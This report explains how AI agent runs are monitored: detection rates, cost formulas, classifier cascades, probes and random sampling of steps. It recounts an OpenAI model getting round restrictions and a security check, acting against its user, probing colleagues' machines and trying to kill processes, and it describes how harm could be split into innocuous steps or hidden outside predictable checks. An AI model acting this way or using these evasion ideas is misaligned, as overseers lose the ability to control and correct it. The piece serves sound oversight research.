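# Monitoring long AI agent runs: what it costs and how well it detects harm spread over many steps

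## What a monitor of a long-running agent has to detect

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many rounds, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company's email. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it the task and a record of everything so far. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and gives the updated record to the model for the next round. This loop ends when the model signals that it has finished, or when the run reaches a limit on time or text. Agents now run like this for hours and sometimes days, mostly without a person watching. Monitoring means checking what they do, during or after the run, for behaviour that the people responsible for them would not accept.

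A step is one action together with its result. A trajectory is the full ordered sequence of steps in one run, and a transcript is the written record of a trajectory. Two transcripts of the same work may differ a good deal in their number of steps, because an agent can rename twenty files with twenty commands or with one short script.

Many transcripts also contain the model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, which is text the model produces while choosing an action. This can be the most useful part for an overseer because it may explain why the model is copying a file, for example, when the command alone doesn't show the purpose. But the reasoning is becoming less dependable. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

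A monitor is a person, program or model that reads some or all of a transcript and judges whether the agent is misbehaving. When the monitor is a language model, its instructions can be short. One set, in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), lists side tasks that the user did not ask for, deliberate sabotage, and attempts to escape oversight, and requires an answer of 1 or 0. Other monitors give a suspicion score, a number for how likely misbehaviour is, and the overseer decides how high a score should raise an alarm.

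Deliberate harm is hard to identify partly because an agent that deletes the wrong file by accident leaves the same line in the transcript as one that meant to, and accidents are common. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 real trajectories as correct or incorrect and marked where each failing run began to go wrong. Invalid actions were the most frequent mistakes, but they mostly followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning, and current models could not reliably locate the failure. So a monitor needs some idea of the benign baseline, meaning how often an honest agent doing the same work makes mistakes or looks suspicious.

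### Recall and false positive rate

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions in a week and the agent does something harmful in 10 of them. If a monitor flags 8 of those 10, its recall, the share of harmful sessions it flags, is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the 990 harmless sessions, its false positive rate, the share of harmless sessions it flags, is 10%. Both numbers are needed to judge a monitor, since one that flags every session has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate. Recall is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody has a full list of the harmful sessions, as they would in a test where the harm was planted.

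When each "case" is a single step rather than a whole run, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many interruptions over a long run. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested monitors that check one action at a time against written rules. When the boundaries of the rules were spelled out, the recall of one model, Jev 1.14, rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. If that lower rate held over a run with 1,000 harmless actions, the monitor would still interrupt the agent about 48 times.

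### Three forms of harm

Harm is concentrated when one or a few steps do the damage and each would look bad to anyone who examined it. For example, an agent running the office of a small building firm might wipe the customer records and their backups one afternoon. The difficulty for the monitor is finding the bad step among thousands of harmless ones soon enough. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* cites an incident registry's report of coding agents destroying a production volume (a store of live data) and every backup in nine seconds.

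A multi-step plan is a set of steps that look harmless individually and do harm only in combination. Suppose the agent adds a nonexistent supplier to the firm's list, orders timber from it two days later, records a false delivery the week after that, and then pays the invoice. The firm loses the money, but each step looks like routine office work, and even the payment matches an order and a delivery record. To catch the plan, a monitor has to consider the four steps together, although hundreds of unrelated steps may lie between them. The plan needs all four steps, however, so an overseer could stop it with a single question about the delivery.

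Diffuse sabotage lacks that weak point, because it consists of many small harmful acts that do serious damage in total but are each hard to tell from an honest mistake. Suppose the agent also prices the firm's 400 jobs a year, and on some of them it leaves out an item or uses an old price for cement, always so that the firm charges too little. An honest agent might get 20 of the 400 wrong, and this one gets 60 wrong. Anyone who examines one of the 60 finds an ordinary mistake, and correcting it recovers very little of the total loss. The evidence is the number of errors and how many of them make the price too low. A monitor can use this evidence only by pooling, which means combining weak evidence from many steps or runs into one judgement, and only if somebody has a decent estimate of how many errors an honest agent would make.

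The distinction between diffuse and concentrated harm comes from Vivek Hebbar's talk *Low-stakes Control* (2025), which is about AI systems that sabotage safety research. Hebbar calls diffuse harm "low-stakes" and concentrated harm "high-stakes".

Which of these forms a harm takes depends partly on the information the monitor has, as well as on what the agent did. If the monitor's input shows that the firm has no current job that needs timber, the order looks bad by itself and the case becomes much closer to concentrated harm. Detection therefore depends heavily on the monitor's view, which is the part of the transcript it gets at each call, and on its cadence, which is how often it is called during a run. A monitor that sees only one step at a time can be excellent at detecting concentrated harm and still have almost no chance of detecting a multi-step plan, however good its judgement.

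### How long the runs have become

*Classifier Context Rot*, a preprint by Martin and Roger on using models as monitors, reports that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so 500,000 tokens of ordinary prose would be about 375,000 words, the length of four novels. Earlier benchmarks for monitors rarely contained transcripts above 100,000 tokens. Models miss more dangerous actions as the transcript grows, so recall figures from those benchmarks may be too high for long runs.

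According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was reporting by late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and had built an entire workplace chat application in that time. More agents are also running at once. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays internal OpenAI figures showing that agents there worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at the same time. The 5.7 days amount to about 46 hours of agent activity a day for each person who might look at it.

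METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a better-known figure, the time horizon, by the difficulty of tasks instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, since only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November update added tasks that take people far longer,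 along with more open-ended ones.

METR explicitly says that the 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview does not mean the model works for 16 hours at a stretch and leaves 16 hours of transcript. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up. A stronger agent can leave a shorter record of the same job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives simulated times on a computer-use benchmark of roughly 40 minutes per task for the new model and 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the new model also scored higher. Difficulty for an AI also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the METR data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from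 30 minutes to 5 hours.

However, METR's remark about speed covers tasks that the agent completes, and at the 50% horizon about half of the attempts fail. A failing agent may continue until it reaches its limit on time or text. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the tasks are all software development. Data from real work support some of his caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. This evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts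 of imminent automation, but it is much less reassuring for an overseer, who has to monitor the failed runs too.

A longer horizon implies that the steps depend more on one another. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long the whole list takes. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. A monitor that sees only one step of such a run often cannot determine whether that step was reasonable.

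### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, and OpenAI was using it internally on a limited basis, under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got through. In one run, it spent about an hour working on the restrictions in its way, then published benchmark results outside the company. This followed the benchmark's instructions but went against its user's. In another run, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and when a security check blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the check.

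The company concluded that many safety controls consider one action at a time, blocking those the rules forbid and asking the user about sensitive ones. In the case of the private solutions, each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. This is a multi-step plan in the sense above, though the model was pursuing the task it had been given, not a hostile aim of its own. The model was easier to catch than an agent that kept quiet about its purpose would be, because a monitor with a wide enough view could read about its getting round the check in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

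OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also gave users better ways to inspect a session and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops, checking for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

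To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. One was an unexplained search through other machines, including a failed attempt on some that belonged to colleagues. Another was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did nothing because it timed out. "Low severity" seems too mild for the second, unless OpenAI was grading only the outcome.

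OpenAI did not publish the replay's recall, its false positive rate, or the number of environments or misaligned actions, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 30% to 60% or from 60% to 95%. Runs also vary, so the model may not have attempted the same thing the second time. More fundamentally, the replay started from incidents OpenAI already knew about, so it could not show how well the monitor detects misbehaviour that nobody had noticed, which probably includes diffuse sabotage. On false alarms, OpenAI says only that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

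OpenAI resumed limited access after the test and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its post. This is mildly reassuring, but the company had changed both the model and the monitor, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor alone. Any circumvention the safeguards missed might also have gone unnoticed.

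## Working out what monitoring costs

The monitor that OpenAI added reads a whole trajectory as it develops. If such a monitor starts from the beginning at every check, it rereads the early steps many times, and on a long run this can cost as much as running the agent. Other designs monitor the same run for a few dollars. Most of the difference comes from how much the monitor reads at each check and how often it checks, so an overseer can estimate the cost before building the monitor.

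### The cost formula

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formula for what a language-model monitor costs on one run. Providers charge by the token, with one price for tokens the model reads (input) and a higher one for tokens it writes (output). If the overseer calls the monitor *k* times, then

> cost = *P* × (*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₖ) + *Q* × *n* × (*O*₁ + *O*₂ + … + *O*ₖ)

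*P* and *Q* are the input and output prices per token. *V*₁ is the length of the view at the first call, and *O*₁ is the length of the monitor's output at that call, usually a short explanation and a suspicion score. *n* is the number of scores the overseer asks for at each call. A single score is noisy, so Pramod and colleagues averaged five from most of their monitors. Prices per token differ roughly tenfold between cheap and expensive models, but view and cadence can change the bill by far more.

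Suppose a run has 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each. The transcript is 500,000 tokens long, which seems quite ordinary for a coding agent, based on Martin and Roger's figures. Suppose also that the monitor's input price is $4 per million tokens, the list price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Reading the transcript once, after the run ends, costs $2.

A single pass at the end can't stop anything, though. The most thorough alternative is to call the monitor after every step and show it everything so far. It reads 500 tokens at the first call, 1,000 at the second and 500,000 at the last. The average is about 250,000 tokens per call, so 1,000 calls use about 250 million tokens and cost about $1,000. Rereading everything once every 50 steps takes 20 calls and 5.25 million tokens, which cost $21, but a harmful step may go unread until the agent has taken another 49.

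The overseer can also show the monitor just the newest 50 steps, plus a 2,000-token summary of what came before. Each of the 20 calls then reads 27,000 tokens, for a total of 0.54 million tokens, or about $2.16. This costs hardly more than the single pass, and the monitor still checks during the run. Whether it can detect harm that spans several 50-step windows depends on what the summary keeps.

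| What the monitor reads | Calls | Tokens read | Cost | Cost if the run is twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, once at the end | 1 | 0.5 million | $2 | $4 |
| Everything so far, after each step | 1,000 | 250 million | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Everything so far, every 50 steps | 20 | 5.25 million | $21 | $82 |
| Newest 50 steps and a summary | 20 | 0.54 million | $2.16 | $4.32 |

If the monitor reads each step only once, doubling the length of a run doubles the cost of monitoring it. If the monitor rereads everything on each call, doubling the length doubles both the number of calls and the average amount it reads per call, so the cost roughly quadruples, which is quadratic growth. Calling the monitor less often makes the bill much smaller, but the growth is still quadratic. Pramod and colleagues say that the gap between the two kinds of growth is smaller in practice than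 in the worst case. But their example transcript has only 72 messages, and at 1,000 steps rereading everything costs 500 times as much as reading each step once.

Giving the monitor the full history improves detection. Part of the benchmark consists of harmful tasks that a user has split into innocent-looking requests. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor built on Google's Gemma 4 flagged 81% of these runs when it saw only the agent's current message and 95% when it saw the full history. Using a smaller model costs less but can also reduce detection. Given the full history, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters also flagged 95%, while one with 2 billion flagged 78%.

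### Output, repeated scores and caching

The example counts only the tokens the monitor reads. Suppose output costs $20 per million tokens and the monitor writes 200 tokens per call. Over 1,000 calls, that adds $4 to the $1,000 spent on reading. For the monitor with 50-step windows, it adds 8 cents. A model also has to write the summaries, and 20 summaries of 2,000 tokens add another 80 cents, so the total rises from $2.16 to about $3.04.

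Output costs much more if the monitor reasons at length before it gives a score. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with versions that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80 on Gemma 4 and by 38 to 113 on Qwen3.6. It made Gemma slightly better at separating harmful runs from harmless ones, but made Qwen slightly worse with all four prompts. At 50 times the output, the explanations in the window design would cost $4 instead of 8 cents, more than all the reading in that design. On this evidence, the reasoning doesn't seem worth the cost, although the benchmark's runs are short and reasoning may help more where the steps are harder to connect.

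The formula multiplies only the output by the number of scores, because a model can read a view once and then produce several answers. This works for an overseer who runs the model on their own machines. Some providers return one answer per request, so five scores take five requests, and the overseer pays for the reading each time. With such a provider, the window design's reading would cost $10.80.

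Prompt caching can recover much of this cost. When a language model reads a text, its intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can therefore store the results for the beginning of a prompt, reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, and charge less for that part. Caching is especially well suited to a monitor that rereads a growing transcript, because each prompt is the previous one with new steps added at the end. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says caching makes it feasible to check a model's answer repeatedly, in the context of the whole exchange, while the model is still writing it.

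If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, rereading after every step falls from $1,000 to about $102, and rereading every 50 steps falls from $21 to about $3.90. The cost still grows quadratically with the length of the run, so doubling the length raises the $102 to about $404. A monitor that reads windows saves almost nothing from caching because each prompt begins with a new summary. At this length, rereading everything every 50 steps therefore costs only about a dollar more than reading windows, when the cost of the summaries is included. The discount applies only if the provider still holds the stored results at the next call, which is less likely when the agent works slowly or the monitor runs rarely.

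### Comparing the monitor's bill with the agent's

Whether $21 is a lot depends on what the run itself costs. An agent reads the conversation so far before each step, so the agent in the example also reads about 250 million tokens. If the agent and the monitor are the same model, that reading costs about $1,000 without caching. A monitor that rereads everything after every step doubles that. Rereading every 50 steps adds about 2%, and a single pass or a set of windows adds about 0.2%.

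These percentages stay the same if the price per token halves, which is one reason to prefer them to the dollar amounts. They also imply that a monitor rereading everything every *k* steps adds roughly one *k*th of the agent's reading cost, however long the run is. A monitor that reads each step once becomes relatively cheaper as the run gets longer, because its cost grows linearly while the agent's grows quadratically.

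Caching lowers the agent's costs too, which raises the monitor's share. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the agent's reading falls to about $102 while a single monitoring pass still costs $2, so the monitor's share rises from 0.2% to 2%. For a monitor that rereads every 50 steps, the share rises to nearly 4%. A harness that drops or summarises old steps also lowers the agent's cost and raises the monitor's share. Counting the agent's own output, which these sums leave out, would lower the share. A published overhead percentage is therefore hard to apply to a different agent without knowing how that agent handles its context.

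Model calls are also only part of the expense. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) consider a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that keeping and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would become impractical, and staff would still have to review the alarms. They recommend monitoring heavily where failure would be serious, so an agent that checks loan applications would be monitored much more than one that summarises meeting notes. In this report's terms, the bank would accept a high ratio of monitor cost to agent cost for the loan agent and a very low one for the meeting-notes agent. It could read only a random sample of the low-risk agents' steps.

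### Passing a few cases to a stronger model

An overseer can spend less without shrinking the view by having a cheap model read everything and pass only the suspicious cases to an expensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost of this arrangement as

> total cost = cost of the filter + *f* × cost of the strong model

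where *f* is the share of harmless cases that the filter passes on. They ignore the harmful cases because these are too rare in real traffic to affect the bill.

In the earlier example, a filter that costs a tenth as much per token as the strong model could read all 20 windows for about 22 cents. If it passed on two of them, the strong model would read those for another 22 cents. The total would be about 43 cents, compared with $2.16 for the strong model to read all 20.

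Filtering saves money but limits what the system can detect, because the strong model checks only what the filter passes on. Suppose there are 100 harmful runs, and the filter passes on the harmful part of 80. If the strong model flags 95% of these, the system catches 76. A perfect strong model would raise this only to 80, the filter's recall. Loosening the filter would help more. If passing on six windows in 20 raises its recall to 95%, the same strong model catches about 90 of the 100 runs, and the cost is about 86 cents, still well under half of $2.16.

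This arrangement is poorly suited to catching a multi-step plan. In the timber fraud described earlier, the new supplier, the order, the delivery record and the payment could fall in four different windows. If the filter classifies each as office work, it sends none of them to the strong model, which then can't connect them. Letting the strong model read more of the transcript after a window is flagged doesn't help if none is flagged, and it also uses up the saving. If each of the two escalations meant reading the whole transcript up to that point, they would cost about $2.10 on average, making the system slightly more expensive than having the strong model read every window.

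*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* found that a filter and a strong model together were sometimes slightly more accurate than the strong model alone. The two made different mistakes, so a loosely set filter removed many more false alarms than real cases. The test used a fixed set of prompts, and the paper warns that the gain may not hold against an adversary who focuses on the weaker model.

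Anthropic runs classifiers, models trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, over conversations with Claude to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a filter about a third the size of the strong classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The filter accounted for about 77% of the total cost, as the formula predicts. An earlier system that ran a single classifier on everything needed 5.4 times as much computation, but a factor of three of that difference came from making the strong classifier more efficient. Making it cheaper still would have saved very little, so the next saving had to come from the filter.

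### Reading the agent's activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a suspicion score. The agent has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the multiplication and addition. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures for Google's Gemma 3 27B. A probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion.

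On prompts about biological weapons, the best probes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost somewhere between 2% and 9% as much to run as the guarded model. The cheaper of these probes cost around 0.1% as much as the guarded model. A monitor made by retraining only the guarded model's last layer cost around 4% and did slightly better than a classifier costing 25%. The cost figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

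A probe that averaged the activations over the whole input did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because the dangerous part of a long text, such as a transcript, may be a tiny fraction of the total. A probe that scored every token, smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens and took the highest value avoided this problem. But this method suits concentrated harm and would probably do little against diffuse sabotage, which may not produce a peak in the scores.

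Anthropic's current system uses a probe as the filter. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier and refused 0.05% of queries. When outside testers tried to break the various versions, this one still had the fewest serious failures per thousand attempts.

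Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the original system's added computing cost as "moderate". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at 23.7%, and gives roughly 1% for the new system "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". The same monitor would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the fall as evidence that monitoring can become affordable, but note that most companies have not made the engineering investment behind it. A company that rents its agent through a provider usually can't build a probe, because it has no access to the model's activations.

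The 1% figure is probably too low for monitoring long agent runs. Anthropic's classifiers look for dangerous information in an exchange, which is rare in ordinary traffic and often immediately recognisable. An agent with access to a company's systems deletes files and handles passwords as part of its job, so a filter may have to pass far more than 5.5% of its steps to the strong model. Because the probe is nearly free, the strong model accounts for almost the whole cost, and passing on 30% of steps would make the system more than five times as expensive.

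### Overheads measured on agents

The published figures for agent monitors come from much smaller tests, and they use different units. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measures cost in model calls. Its monitor, RGE, estimates whether a run still matches the task the user authorised. RGE makes one call at the start to work out what the task requires, then about one call per step to turn the step into a fixed set of labels. Ordinary code then updates the scores and decides whether to intervene.

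The cost of calling a monitor after every step depends on how much of the run each call includes. In the 1,000-step example, the monitor could read anywhere from 0.5 million to 250 million tokens. RGE's calls include the earlier steps, the current step and a running memory of progress. If they include the earlier steps in full, the number of tokens read would be near the top of that range.

Khan and Khan (2026) report in *The Cognitive Companion* that a monitor which prompts the agent's own model after every second step added 10–12% to computation. The monitor reads the three most recent steps and writes at most 80 tokens, so its total computation grows linearly with the length of the run. If the agent rereads its growing history at each step, its own computation grows faster than that, and the monitor's share should fall below 10% on a long run. A second version, which used a probe, had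 no measurable overhead. This was a feasibility study on a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, with runs of six steps and a probe trained on 35 labelled examples. The monitors looked for loops and loss of focus, which are easier to recognise from three steps than sabotage is.

*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the overhead of DART, an activation monitor for agents, in seconds. It tests DART on six open models running on local hardware. After each new message or tool result, DART reads the agent's activations at one layer and measures how far they have moved in a direction associated with harmful runs. These movements add up to the distance between the starting point and the current one, so DART can assess the run so far without rereading it.

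This took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step, while a complete agent step took 3.9 seconds on Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models. A rival approach, in which a second model simulates what the agent might do next, added about 6.7 seconds per step when Wang and colleagues re-created it.

DART flagged every harmful run on one benchmark, with an average false positive rate of 12%. On another, where only about a quarter of the messages and tool results carried harmful instructions, it flagged 60–85% of the harmful runs, depending on the model, with no false alarms. Harmless activity also shifts the model's activations, and before Wang and colleagues corrected for this drift, DART flagged only 7–40% of the harmful runs there. Those runs averaged 6.7 monitored messages and tool results. Drift has far more time to build up over 1,000 steps, so DART's low cost may carry over to long runs more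 easily than its detection rate.

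## Checking a random sample of steps

Even the cheapest designs in the cost example have a model read every step once, which a person rarely has time to do. At a minute per step, a person would need 83 hours, about two working weeks, to read a 5,000-step run, but just over four hours to read 250 steps chosen at random. Sampling also reduces the cost of using an expensive model, and the overseer can calculate in advance how likely the sample is to catch a problem.

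### The chance of catching a harmful step

Suppose a run has *n* steps and *k* of them are harmful. The overseer draws *m* steps at random, giving every step the same chance, and the monitor reads them. Any particular harmful step is in the sample with probability *m*/*n* and outside it with probability 1 − *m*/*n*. All *k* are outside it with probability of about (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ, so

> chance that the sample contains a harmful step ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)ᵏ

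This is approximate because the monitor never reads the same step twice, which makes the true chance very slightly higher.

The monitor also has to recognise the harm. Let *d* be the chance that it recognises a harmful step when it reads one, which is its recall on single steps. Each harmful step then raises an alarm with probability *d* × *m*/*n*, and

> chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − *d* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

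For a run of 5,000 steps and a sample of 250, the two formulas give:

| Harmful steps in the run | Sample contains at least one | Monitor recognises at least one, if *d* is 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% |

With 50 harmful steps, the sample contains an average of 2.5 of them and the monitor recognises 0.5, so it often recognises none. To raise detection from 40% to 90%, it would have to read about 1,125 steps. Since *d* and *m* appear only as a product, doubling the monitor's recall on single steps raises detection exactly as much as doubling the sample. Neither helps much against concentrated harm, because even a perfect monitor has to read 90% of the run to have a 90% chance of catching one bad step.

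The 40% is also too high if the monitor's mistakes are correlated. Suppose all 50 harmful steps use the same outdated price for cement, and only one monitor in five has the current price. That monitor detects every harmful step in its sample, while the other four detect none. The chance of detection is then a fifth of 92%, or about 18%, and a larger sample can't raise it above 20%.

### What a clean sample proves

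Suppose the monitor reads 300 random steps and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all steps were harmful and the monitor recognised every harmful step it read, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of all steps are harmful. In general, when the monitor finds no harmful steps, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 divided by the number of steps it read. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

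In a run of 5,000 steps, 1% is 50 steps, enough to carry out the four-step timber fraud twelve times. To be 95% confident that the run contains no harmful steps, the monitor would have to read 4,750 steps. If the monitor recognises only one harmful step in five, the limit rises to 5%, so a clean sample of 300 steps is compatible with up to 250 harmful steps in the run.

The limit applies only to the full set of steps the overseer sampled from. If the 300 steps come from a week's work by a thousand agents, probably less than 1% of that week's steps were harmful, but one agent could still have spent its whole run doing harm.

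### Steps, checkpoints or whole runs

A monitor with many runs to check can read a few steps from each or read a few runs from start to finish. Suppose there are 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, 10 of the runs are harmful, and the monitor can read 5% of all steps. If each harmful run contains 50 harmful steps and the monitor recognises one in five of those it reads, sampling steps at random from every run catches about four of the 10 harmful runs. Reading 50 randomly chosen runs in full catches only about half a harmful run on average, because few of the harmful runs are selected, though the monitor catches nearly all that are. If each harmful run contains just one harmful step, both methods catch the same number of harmful runs on average.

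Sampling whole runs is much better than sampling individual steps for detecting multi-step plans. A 5% sample of steps contains all four steps of the timber fraud about once in 160,000 runs, while a 5% sample of runs contains the complete fraud one time in 20.

A monitor can also examine the state of the work, such as the firm's files and accounts, at random checkpoints instead of examining the agent's actions. This works well for harm that leaves a lasting trace. For example, a nonexistent supplier added to the firm's list stays there, so a monitor can find it at any later checkpoint. But if the agent emails customer records to a stranger, the records don't change, so checking them wouldn't reveal the leak.

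### More checks on riskier actions

Under uniform sampling, most checks go to steps that could do little damage. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 steps delete data, send money or change permissions. The overseer could use 200 of the 250 checks on those and 50 on the other 4,500. This raises the chance of checking any given harmful step in the risky group from 5% to 40%, but lowers it to 1.1% in the other group.

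If 80% of the harmful steps are in the risky group, this sample contains about 32% of all harmful steps, more than six times as many as a uniform sample. If none are, it contains far fewer than a uniform sample. Checking some of the apparently safe steps limits the damage from a wrong guess and lets the overseer estimate how much harm there is. The monitor read one in 90 steps in the safer group and two in five in the risky group, so in that estimate each harmful step found counts as 90 in the safer group and 2.5 in the risky group.

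### How much context to show

A sampled step can be impossible to judge without context, but adding context quickly uses up the savings from sampling. At 500 tokens per step, the whole run is 2.5 million tokens, which cost $10 to read once at the earlier price of $4 per million. Reading only the 250 sampled steps costs 50 cents. Adding the ten steps before and the ten steps after each one raises the cost to $10.50, slightly more than reading the whole run. Adding everything that came before each one raises it to about $1,250 without caching. Adding only a 1,000-token description of the task and the work so far to each one brings the total to $1.50, plus the cost of writing the descriptions.

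Without the right context, a monitor can miss a multi-step plan even if the sample includes all its steps. If the monitor judges the four steps of the timber fraud one by one, *d* is close to zero for each, and the chance of detection is also close to zero, even if the monitor reads all 5,000 steps.

Showing the monitor neighbouring steps wouldn't help here, because the four steps are days apart. Whenever a sampled step mentions the supplier, the overseer could instead search the transcript for the supplier's name and show the monitor every match. One sampled payment could then reveal the whole fraud, but only if the steps share something the overseer can search for, so diffuse sabotage would still need pooling.

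### Why checks should be unpredictable

A monitor that reads every twentieth step reads 5% of the run, but an agent that knows the pattern can put all its harmful steps in the other 95%. If the monitor picks steps at random, the formulas above hold wherever the agent puts its harmful steps, as long as the agent can't tell which steps the monitor will read.

Game theorists have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the party being inspected sees each inspection as it happens. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control research in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. Melvin Dresher set out the basic game in a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. In this game, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee decides in which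 period to break the rules, if at all.

In a game with two periods and one inspection, suppose the inspectee gains 1 from a violation that succeeds and loses 1 if caught. An inspector who always inspects in the same period leaves the other unchecked. Choosing the period by coin toss is better, because an inspectee who violates at once then gains nothing on average. But one who waits can see whether the inspection has been used and violate only if it has, for an average gain of 0.5. The inspector does best by inspecting in the first period with probability one third, which limits the inspectee's average gain to one third under either strategy.

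The general solution is in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability

> *p* = *s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) / *s*(*n*, *m*), where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ for *i* = 0, 1, …, *m*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and *b* is the penalty for a detected violation as a multiple of the gain from a successful one. If being caught only ends the game, *b* is 0 and the formula reduces to *m*/*n*. An overseer with 250 checks for 5,000 steps would check the first step with 5% probability. If 100 checks were left with 2,500 steps to go, the probability for the next step would be 4%. This rule makes every set of 250 steps equally likely to be checked, so it is uniform random sampling carried out during the run. A heavier penalty makes waiting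 relatively more attractive to the inspectee, so the inspector should save more of the budget for later.

Von Stengel also proved that the best schedule does not depend on how many violations the inspectee plans or has already got away with, as long as the penalty for each is proportional to its gain. An overseer can therefore use the schedule without knowing either number. The inspector can also commit openly to the inspection probabilities, an idea Michael Maschler introduced in 1966. The inspectee's best response is then to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. So an overseer could publish the sampling rate, but should keep secret which steps the monitor will read.

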